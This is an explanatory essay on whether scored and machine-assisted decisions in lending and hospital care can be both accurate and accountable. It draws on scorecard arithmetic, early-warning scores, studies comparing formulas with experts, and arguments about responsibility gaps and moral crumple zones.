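# Accuracy and accountability in machine-assisted decisions in finance and healthcare

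## How a scored decision is made and what accountability requires

Many decisions about loans, insurance and hospital care now start from a score, a number that usually estimates how likely some outcome is, such as an applicant repaying a loan or a patient soon getting worse. Software calculates the score from records about the person, and the organisation changes its action when the score crosses a threshold, for example from approving a loan to refusing it. Lenders began to sort applicants by statistics in the 1930s, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume. Newer tools include decision models, which return probabilities over answers fixed in advance and write no text.

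Supporters of scoring point to its accuracy, the share of decisions that match the outcome or reference answer used to check them. Critics worry about accountability, a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Both concerns apply to particular steps between the data and the outcome.

### A loan application

A loan applicant states their job, income and debts. The lender adds a report from a credit bureau, which collects payment histories from other lenders, and scores all this information using a scorecard, a table of points for each fact.

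Someone built that table from past accounts. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) is a manual chapter for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises US banks. Its text, which dates from March 2007, describes the usual sample as at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the bank rejected. Banks define "bad" differently, but for ordinary borrowers it normally includes payments 90 days or more overdue and debts that the bank has written off.

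The standard method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of facts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A scorecard built with logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds of default. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, an open textbook chapter, works through the arithmetic for 4,000 invented borrowers, about a fifth of whom default. It uses only two facts about each borrower, the ratio of debt to income and the type of employment. The values of each fact are grouped into bins, and each bin gets a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the share of all good borrowers (those who don't default) in that bin divided by the share of all bad borrowers in it. Debt ratios from 0.25 up to 0.40 hold 26.2% of the good borrowers and 20.3% of the bad, so the bin's weight is log(0.2615 / 0.2029) = 0.25, which means its borrowers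 are a little safer than average. Self-employment has a weight of −0.07, which means self-employed borrowers are a little riskier than average.

The regression then supplies the weights. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.32 who is self-employed, the log-odds of default are

−1.363 − 1.065 × 0.253 − 1.158 × (−0.070) = −1.552,

which corresponds to a default probability of 17.5%.

Converting this to points requires two conventions. In the textbook's version, 600 points represent odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower repays, and each additional 20 points doubles the odds. These give the formula score = 487.1 + 28.85 × log(odds of repayment), where 28.85 is 20 divided by log 2. Because the log-odds are a sum, dividing the constant equally among the characteristics gives each bin its own number of points. The applicant gets 271.0 points for the debt ratio and 260.9 for self-employment, for a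 total of 531.9. A salaried applicant with the same debt ratio would get 276.5 for employment and 547.5 in total.

Suppose the lender rejects anyone who scores below 540, which on this scale corresponds to a default probability of about 13.8%. The self-employed applicant is rejected and the salaried one is approved, and a loan officer can see exactly where the 15.6-point difference between them comes from. The bank chooses the threshold rather than taking it from the regression. As the FDIC describes, it weighs the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. A bank that wants to grow can lower the threshold and accept more defaults.

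FICO scores, the best-known US bureau scores, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the following 24 months, so a lender may wait two years to learn whether an approval was right. If the lender refuses the self-employed applicant, nobody learns whether they would have repaid the loan. Developers make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, because lending to them just to find out would cost too much.

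### A patient on a ward

Hospitals also use scores, some simple enough to work out on paper. British hospitals use NEWS2, an early warning score for adult patients set out in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017). Staff score six measurements (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature) by how far each departs from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

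A patient who is on oxygen but whose other measurements are normal scores 2 points, so a nurse assesses the patient and staff repeat the measurements at least every four to six hours. If the patient becomes confused during the night, that adds 3 points and brings the total to 5, the threshold for an urgent response. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse must then tell the medical team immediately and request an urgent assessment, and staff must repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7 points, the case becomes an emergency for a team with critical care skills.

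A group of experts defined those weights after reviewing existing scores, rather than deriving them by regression. The College concedes that the evidence available to guide the group was "very limited and far from optimal". The group needed a trigger sensitive enough to bring help, but not so sensitive that staff would tire of alerts.

Other clinical scores begin with a regression, much as the loan scorecard does, and then round the results to whole points. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction score (DASHI)*, which concerns heart and circulatory events after acute respiratory infections, assigns two points to the added risk of being 20 years older and converts every other risk factor to the nearest point on that scale. *Development of BK polyomavirus-associated nephropathy risk prediction in kidney transplant recipients* divides each regression weight by the smallest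 one and rounds, so weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6, for example, would become 1, 2 and 3 points. Rounding loses some precision but lets a clinician add up the score at the bedside. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a 13-step guide, recommends that developers first decide which patients the model is for, what outcome it predicts, who will use it and which decisions it will inform.

Software can monitor patients continuously. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary machine-learning score built into a widely used hospital records system, draws on vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. At 11 hospitals of the RWJBarnabas Health group in New Jersey, the system recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team when a patient enters the highest-risk category. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response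 Teams*, defines that category as a score above 60. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that, among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share of stays in which the team came rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the hospitals trained staff and changed their alerts at the same time. The researchers credit the combination, so the fall in deaths is evidence about the whole programme and only indirectly about the score.

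### Wrong scores, and scores that mean what they state

A false positive flags a case that lacks the condition, as when the system marks an applicant who would have repaid as a likely defaulter, or sends a team to a patient who was never in danger. A false negative misses a case that has the condition, such as an approved borrower who defaults or a patient who collapses despite a low score. If the scoring system stays the same, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

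False positives can easily outnumber correct alerts when the condition is rare. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays, in 4.6% of which the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care. They set the thresholds so that each score caught about as many deteriorations as the original NEWS does at 5 points. Among readings that crossed the threshold, the share followed by a deterioration within 24 hours ranged from 6.3% for the Epic index to 17.3% for the best performer, a machine-learning score called eCART. Even with eCART, more than four in five flags were false positives, though some may have concerned patients whom staff treated in time. The original NEWS, which needs no computer, outperformed the Epic index, which RWJBarnabas used in the programme after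 which deaths fell.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives each case in a group an 80% chance of an outcome, about 80% of them should have that outcome. The FDIC gives the example of a credit bureau chart on which 1 in 20 people with a certain score go bad, at a bank where 5 in 20 do. The fault is easy to overlook because the scores may still rank borrowers correctly by risk. *New horizons in prediction modelling using machine learning* makes the same point about clinical models, which can separate sick patients from healthy ones well and still give inaccurate probabilities. For the lender above, a badly calibrated scorecard would rank applicants in the same order, but lending at 540 points would bring a much larger loss than the bank had accepted.

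### Three arrangements, and three things people call accuracy scoring

A score's influence on a decision depends on where people are involved in the process. Sometimes the score is advice and a person decides. The Royal College of Physicians, for example, describes NEWS2 as an aid to clinical assessment and wants professionals to override the score whenever they think the patient needs more care. People also decide in Stanford's *AI-Enabled Clinical Deterioration Prevention Workflow*, where a predicted risk above 20% triggers an alert to the nurse and junior doctors, who check the patient and confer about what to do.

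In another arrangement, the machine decides and a person reviews the decision, so a refusal stands unless a loan officer changes it. The machine can also decide alone, in which case the applicant gets an answer that no employee has looked at.

One organisation can use all three arrangements with a single scorecard. Some banks have an employee judge applications that score within a set band. A bank could also automate every decision outside that band and have staff recheck a sample of the refusals. An arrangement therefore applies to a particular decision, and one product can use more than one. At RWJBarnabas, the software summons the team without human approval but only advises on treatment.

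The phrase "scored for accuracy" causes trouble too, because it covers different practices:

- Someone checks a system against outcomes, as Edelson and colleagues did with the six hospital scores.
- A customer or patient receives a score. The applicant's 531.9 points are a prediction about a person, and they carry no information on how often such predictions come true.
- Someone grades a professional's decisions. The nearest case in banking is the override, where an employee departs from the scorecard. The FDIC expects managers to track how overridden loans perform, which falls just short of grading the individual employee.

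A scoring system, an individual score and a staff decision to override that score need separate evidence. A well-tested system can still give an applicant the wrong score if the applicant's file contains errors. A bank that tracks overrides can see whether the loans its staff approved despite a low score were repaid, but it has no repayment record for the loans they refused despite a good score.

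### Who would have to answer

Every scored decision involves several parties. The developer is the firm or team that builds the system, and the deployer is the bank, insurer, hospital or other organization that uses it in decisions about people.

| Position | In the loan | On the ward | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Credit bureau, other lenders | Nurses, laboratories | Whether the record is right |
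| Developer | Scoring company or the bank's own modellers | Software vendor or expert group | Which facts count, and how much |
| Deployer | Bank | Hospital | Whether to use the score, and the threshold |
| Reviewer | Loan officer | Nurse, doctor, response team | Whether to follow the score in this case |
| Person affected | Applicant | Patient | Often only whether to object |

The party responsible for a score does not always know how it is produced. The FDIC notes that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share their formulas, so a bank may have to work from outsiders' validation reports while its management remains responsible for the validation. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* warns that with complex machine-learning models, even the lender may not know what drives a score.

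Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the most useful definition for deciding whether anyone in such a chain is accountable. The definition comes from public administration, in a study of European Union institutions, but it transfers well. For Bovens, accountability ties an actor to a forum: the actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a court, a regulator, a professional association or a superior.

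Each part of the definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. Publishing a scorecard is transparency, which gives a forum material to work with but does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Consulting patients before buying a system is participation, which comes too early because accountability concerns past conduct. A voluntary statement to the public does not qualify either, because no one is obliged to make it and no forum questions the speaker. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but prefers that word to "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone yet still obtain redress for people. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism. A conscientious bank may have the virtue without answering to anyone.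 The scorecard cannot be the actor, because it has no conduct to justify and cannot suffer consequences.

A wronged person may want four separate things from an accountability mechanism: an explanation, a correction, a sanction and compensation. Suppose the self-employed applicant's card issuer never reported the card's credit limit to the bureau. According to the FDIC, some scoring models then use the highest past balance as the limit. The applicant therefore seems to be using nearly all the available credit, and the score drops. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate. An explanation would tell the applicant that heavy use of credit lowered the score. A correction would put the limit on file and have the bank score the case again. A sanction, such as a regulator's fine, would fall on whoever ignored the complaint, and compensation would pay back the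 extra interest. Any of these can happen without the others. The bank may explain the score clearly without correcting it, and a fine paid to the state doesn't reimburse the applicant. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, is one part of accountability.

### The question of compatibility

The question is whether a bank, insurer, hospital or app can gain accuracy by letting scores determine more of its decisions while still meeting two conditions. An identifiable person or organisation must explain every decision to a forum that can impose consequences, and the person affected must be able to get an error corrected and harm repaired.

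There are three main views on how machine-assisted decisions affect accountability. One is that measured accuracy improves it, because a recorded score can be checked against what happened later, unlike a loan officer's or doctor's unrecorded hunch. Another is that delegating decisions to machines leaves no one answerable for some harms, because no person had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed. This is called a responsibility gap. The third is that institutions can have both accuracy and accountability if they assign the duties to explain decisions, correct errors and pay for harm before they start using the system.

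## The case that measured accuracy improves accountability

People who hold this view argue that a score usually replaces a loan officer, doctor or official weighing a case in their head. Two loan officers may reach different decisions on the same file. Neither writes down how much weight they gave each fact, and few employers later compare the decisions with what happened. With a scoring system, anyone who has the records can compare every score with its outcome, run a rival system on the same cases and correct what went wrong.

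The argument depends on scores usually being at least as accurate as experts, a claim researchers have been testing for almost a century.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which a person considers the facts and forms an impression, from mechanical or statistical prediction, in which a fixed procedure always gives the same answer for the same facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each parolee, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole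 but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of the cases undecided.

Experts can have more information than a formula and still predict no better. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, more test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were roughly as accurate as the equation's for female students and less accurate for male students.

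In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the book that made the question controversial. He found that the formula equalled or beat the expert in all but one, and that study's statistics later turned out to be inflated.

Grove, Zald and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). They gathered English-language studies from the 1920s onwards that tested at least one human and one mechanical prediction about health or behaviour, and found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. They excluded studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, and comparisons in which experts could skip hard cases but the formula could not. They counted each study once, using the median difference between the two methods, and judged one method better only when the gap was at least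 as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct.

Of 136 studies, the formula was more accurate in 64, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. The expert had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and the formula never had more than the expert. Experience and professional training made little difference. The eight studies that favored experts had nothing obvious in common, though Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field where clinicians do better. In a separate meta-analysis of 67 studies from mental health practice, statistical prediction had a 13% advantage in the most rigorous sample.

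Formulas and experts were about equally accurate in nearly half of the studies, so the evidence shows that formulas are rarely less accurate, which is a weaker claim than that they are usually more accurate. Grove and Meehl think this is enough to favor formulas, because a formula generally costs less than an expert's time. They are also impatient with practitioners who say they use both methods. When the formula and the expert disagree about a dental school applicant, the school must still decide whether to admit the applicant, so it needs to know which prediction to follow.

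### What scoring has done in lending

In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced a system that decides by itself whether to lend and on what terms, a job known as underwriting. The lender kept its human underwriters and assigned each application at random to the machine or to a person. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) covers about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships, and the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted. Profit on the human underwriters' loans was 26.4%. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

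Borrowers whose loans were decided by the machine also paid interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. Fewer defaults benefit both the lender and borrowers, but some of the extra profit presumably came from the higher rates, so it does not necessarily show that the machine's decisions were more accurate. The lender also did not learn what would have happened if it had lent to the applicants it rejected.

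The published version of *Rise of the Machines* shows that human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results worsened sharply while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Many people would have expected the reverse, since an experienced underwriter might notice something in a thin credit file that a formula misses.

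*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) found a setting where that expectation held. The study covered 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, with nearly 500,000 customers between them. Credit2B, whose advisory board includes Costello, gave all the suppliers credit scores and recommended credit limits for their customers. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers an on-screen slider for moving the recommended limit up or down. Those suppliers' customers later paid better and had better credit scores than the other half's.

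The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly owned firms or for private firms on social media. When suppliers competed hard for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more orders. Costello and colleagues caution that they did not set out to compare the best machine with the best-informed lender.

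The two experiments are easier to reconcile if people's advantage comes from information the machine lacks. A supplier dealing with a small customer learns things that never reach a scoring company, whereas a car lender's underwriter probably works from much the same application as the machine. People may also add more when they are suspicious of a score. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.

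An older study suggests that credit scoring can help lenders profit from extending credit as well as from refusing it. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) estimates that profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan when a large car finance company adopted automated credit scoring. About half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers and the rest from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones.

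Scoring can also open lending to people whom conventional methods leave out, such as recent immigrants with no credit history in their new country. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* describes research on Upstart, a US online lender that uses AI to assess applicants. A traditional model would have rejected more than 30% of the borrowers with credit scores below 680 whom Upstart funded. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that Upstart approved applicants with low credit scores twice as often as a hypothetical conventional lender would. The evidence on speed is less consistent. Jansen and colleagues cite research in which automation shortened mortgage processing, and other research in which it did not always make financial institutions faster.

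These gains may not last through a shock that the training data did not contain. Later research on US car loans found that defaults on automatically underwritten loans worsened substantially during the pandemic relative to loans that people had underwritten, especially among riskier borrowers. The machine had done comparatively well with riskier borrowers in the earlier experiment.

### What scoring has done in medical care

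Doctors' decisions about testing for heart attacks show how much error can go unnoticed when nobody compares judgement with outcomes. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model to predict heart attack risk among emergency patients and looked for cases where doctors' decisions differed from its predictions. The doctor could have made a mistake or seen something missing from the record, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked what happened to the patients.

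The analysis found that doctors made mistakes in both directions. They tested many patients whose predicted risk was low and who gained nothing from the test. They also left high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die. Doctors on some shifts tested more patients than those on others, for reasons that had little to do with the patients, and this variation supported the same conclusion. A hospital that simply paid doctors to order fewer tests would therefore risk losing useful tests along with wasteful ones. However, the analysis looked back at past care and did not show what doctors would do if they could see the risk score.

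In the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without the software. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 in the comparison group. Their false positive rate was 1.5%, versus 1.4% in the comparison group, and they did 44% fewer readings.

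Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the software was no worse on this measure, and it did. Because women were assigned to groups at random, this is much firmer evidence than the before-and-after fall in deaths at RWJBarnabas. It applies to software that divides up radiologists' work, since radiologists still decided which women to call back.

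Clinicians' decisions can improve without patients noticing a difference. Korom and colleagues (2025), working with the clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Doctors who graded a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. Patients' reports of how they fared did not differ significantly between the groups.

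### Why a fixed rule is easier to inspect

A system can be accurate on average and still treat some people wrongly, so supporters also need to show that scoring makes these cases easier to find. Their best example is discrimination. Suppose a bank turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. If loan officers made the decisions, an investigator can ask them why, but they may conceal their reasons or misremember them.

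A scoring model gives the investigator more to examine. Its developer had to choose which outcome to predict, which past cases to learn from and which facts to use, and the investigator can question each choice. The investigator can also resubmit an application with one fact changed and compare the scores. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, argue that algorithms must be specified far more precisely than human decisions usually can be, and that this helps people detect discrimination. They accept that algorithms, as organisations currently use them, can also increase the risk of discrimination.

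*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* recounts how a US campaign group tested Upstart by submitting loan applications for three people with the same degree, job and income who had attended different colleges. The applicants from Howard University, a historically Black college, and New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, faced significantly higher fees and interest rates than the one from New York University. The group did not need to see Upstart's model to run this test. A human underwriter might have become suspicious after receiving three nearly identical applications.

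The test revealed a difference but not its cause. The gap might reflect real differences in default risk that result from past discrimination, or the model might have exaggerated those differences. The cause is clearer in a mortgage example from the same chapter. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US government-sponsored companies, guarantee lenders against default for a fee that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Borrowers who match on both should therefore pay the same interest rate, yet Hispanic and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a home. Because the fee follows a known rule, the researchers could largely rule out credit risk as the reason.

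Running a machine alongside human decision-makers can also expose the humans' habits. The car lender in the random-assignment experiment restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Its human underwriters had to outbid other lenders to win loans, and risky borrowers just under the limit were easier to win. Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters' borrowers just below 125% were unusually risky and got unusually low rates. After 36 months, the default rate on the machine's loans in that band was 8 percentage points lower. The machine's half of the applications gave the lender a comparison it would otherwise have lacked.

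### Proven accuracy in place of an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, careful testing matters more than explanation. His argument is the best-known reply in that field to the objection that nobody can properly inspect a model whose workings nobody understands.

London asks why people expect experts to explain themselves. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the relevant causes well enough to calculate with them. Doctors seldom understand causes that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory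 was false. Doctors who adjust a treatment for an unusual patient often rely on associations they could not fully explain.

Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it can expose patients to avoidable errors. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no good reason to expect some benefit in exchange for the lost accuracy.

The standard counterexample is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than average. They were safer only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of the score could have killed them, and researchers who noticed the problem preferred a less accurate model they could read and adjust. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care. The danger lay in using it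 to judge who would be most at risk without that care. A readable model could even encourage this error, since people easily mistake an association they understand for a cause.

London proposes restricting each system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the system on varied groups of patients, then compare it with usual care in a prospective trial, and hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

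The comparison with drugs is persuasive partly because drug regulators already exist and can refuse approval. The comparison is less helpful to an individual patient. A hospital could justify a tested but opaque score to a regulator, but if the score missed a patient's decline, the hospital could not tell the patient which fact in the file caused the error, or whether that fact was wrong. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

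### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applies a similar argument to law. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq concludes that people should not have a general right to have a human decide.

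The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one official took the trouble to look. It seems obvious that everyone should have access to such an official.

Huq's answer is that, across all cases, human reviewers introduce errors of their own as well as removing the machine's. When probation officers override risk scores, for example, overall accuracy tends to fall. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places nearly doubled. The people who appeal are also not necessarily those whose cases the machine decided wrongly. Money, education and social class are likely to affect who appeals, and a reviewer cannot easily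 tell an honest account from an invented one. Each undeserved success does harm, for example by sending a benefit to the wrong family.

Huq therefore proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The term covers more than statistical calibration. At a minimum, Huq wants a system to be free of flawed training data, meet its industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq's essay for the magazine Psyche, applies the idea to appeals against grades. On this view, a student should complain that the algorithm fails systematically, rather than that it got one grade wrong.

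Taylor's case exposes a weakness in this proposal. If the background check was accurate overall and she was unlucky, she would have no claim even though the error left her without a home. Much of Huq's evidence also concerns reviewers who replaced a prediction with their own. Taylor's problem was a false record, which an official can correct without questioning the formula before having the machine score the case again. The studies of overrides give little reason to think that such corrections make a system less accurate.

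Huq also argues that machines should not decide where there is no measurable outcome to predict or where the decision involves a moral judgement. The article deals only with decisions by the state, so it does not establish a right against a private bank or hospital.

### From records to consequences

An audit can show that a system works badly without obliging anyone to respond. To meet Bovens's definition of accountability, supporters of scoring must also show that someone outside the organisation can access the records, and that someone has the power to act on them.

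Access often depends on the organisation's goodwill. Researchers could compare the car lender's machine with its staff because the lender had records of both and the researchers could use them. Credit2B helped set up the slider experiment. An organisation with embarrassing results has less reason to cooperate. Huq notes that government agencies may even have an incentive to leave faulty records uncorrected, since errors can save them money.

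Even with access, the organisation decides what counts as a fault. At the car lender, the underwriters' habit of favouring risky borrowers just below the 125% limit lost the lender money, so it appeared in the results as poor performance. The machine's higher interest rates appeared as part of its success, though a borrower might have classified the two differently.

Outsiders can sometimes test a system without being given access to it, but they lack the power to make anyone act on the results. The campaign group that tested Upstart could publish its findings but had no authority to order a refund or a new model. Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic index performed poorly against NEWS, but this did not require RWJBarnabas or any other hospital to change systems.

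People with power may also disregard accuracy. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Huq recounts that in 2018 officials abandoned it under pressure from residents, went back to human decisions, and found far fewer defective pipes. The city's accountability to its residents led it to use a less accurate method.

The history of clinical prediction poses a problem for this view. Researchers had repeatedly measured experts' errors, yet Grove and Meehl complained in 1996 that most professionals still relied on their own judgement after 66 years of research favouring formulas.

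London and Huq avoid this difficulty because London relies on a regulator and Huq on a court, and both institutions have authority. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese likewise supports government AI on the condition that it is thoroughly tested and repeatedly audited, and he notes that governments around the world are starting to write these requirements into rules. When a regulator or court can demand the records and order a change, scoring gives it better evidence than a loan officer's or doctor's memory would. If no regulator or court has that power, the evidence mainly helps the organisation that owns the system.

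## The case that delegation leaves no one answerable

Critics doubt that a regulator or court with good records could always work out who was at fault, as supporters of scoring assume. They argue that when an organisation hands a decision to a machine, even investigators who can see everything may find that nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. They add that organisations often hold the wrong person responsible instead, and that an accurate prediction doesn't by itself entitle a bank or hospital to decide someone's case.

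### Matthias's argument from unpredictability

The programmer-turned-philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for what it does. If the brakes fail without any warning in the manual, people stop blaming the operator, who had too little control. Matthias then argues roughly as follows:

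1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could predict and control it well enough.
2. Some machines learn, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what they will do.
3. Neither of them, therefore, is morally responsible or legally liable for the harm such machines cause.
4. Society must either give up these machines, which is unrealistic, or face harms that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot assign to anyone.

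The second premise fits some scores much better than others. The loan scorecard has fixed weights, so its developer could have calculated the self-employed applicant's score before the applicant contacted the bank. The same is true of NEWS2 on the hospital ward. A developer who trains a complex model on thousands of facts, and retrains it every few months, knows much less about how it will treat an unusual case.

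The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version applies to more scoring systems, but it has the awkward consequence that a lender could reduce its responsibility by buying a model it understands less well.

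### Many hands

Responsibility can also disappear even when every part of a system is predictable. In the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them did enough, or knew enough, to be blamed for it.

The applicant whose card issuer never reported a credit limit is a good example. The issuer may have broken no rule, and the credit bureau passed on what it received. The scoring company's substitute for the missing limit may be a reasonable guess for many people. The bank set its threshold from past losses, and the loan officer only delivered the refusal. Each of the five can truthfully say that the refusal wouldn't have happened without someone else.

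Trade secrecy makes the problem worse. Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023), in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It*, explain that lenders and insurers who buy a scoring tool may have to rely on the supplier's own account of whether it is fair. They also accuse financial firms of deliberately using the law to avoid scrutiny. This diagnosis differs from Matthias's, because the lender's ignorance comes from a contract it signed, and it could have insisted on a right to inspect the model.

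AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one, involve more parties in a decision. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, conclude that when such a system fails, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), an essay on how workers take the blame for AI agents, describes a similar idea from the journal *Digital Society*, a "responsibility cascade" in which moral responsibility diminishes from one step to the next.

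### The worker who answers for the machine

After an accident, people usually find someone to blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examined several high-profile accidents in automated systems, along with their press coverage, and argued that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over the system. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation unrelated to the hospital software company, explains that the moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Misplaced blame can also hide a responsibility gap, since a company that has disciplined an employee appears to have dealt with the matter.

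Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers about the AI systems they used. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, and all had used their system for at least three months. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at the workplace, where the workers also demonstrated the system.

The doctors kept the final decision and mostly wanted help checking the machine's suggestions. The five finance workers had much less authority. Automated systems approved or refused loans, and the workers had to tell customers why. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer remembered two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and he could offer little more than an apology. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record" and describe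 the underlying problem as an asymmetry between accountability and authority, in which workers still answer for decisions that the machine now makes.

In the management jobs, everyone came to expect workers to follow the system's output. A recruiting director said that staff usually followed its recommendation because choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending". In such a workplace, employees take a personal risk when they depart from a recommendation but need no excuse for following a bad one.

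Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Each role corresponded mainly to one industry, so the study can't separate the effects of letting a machine decide from the effects of working in a bank. The finance workers described a duty to explain, which is milder than the blame Elish describes. In Bovens's terms, they faced a customer who could ask questions but had little power to impose consequences, and the workers didn't know the answers. The managers who bought the systems and the developers who built them were probably better placed to answer, but the researchers did not interview them.

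According to SmarterArticles, Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić reported on a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. They found that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions the workers had not made. This duty tended to turn into pressure to go along with the machine if workers had no continuing chance to learn from those who heard their explanations.

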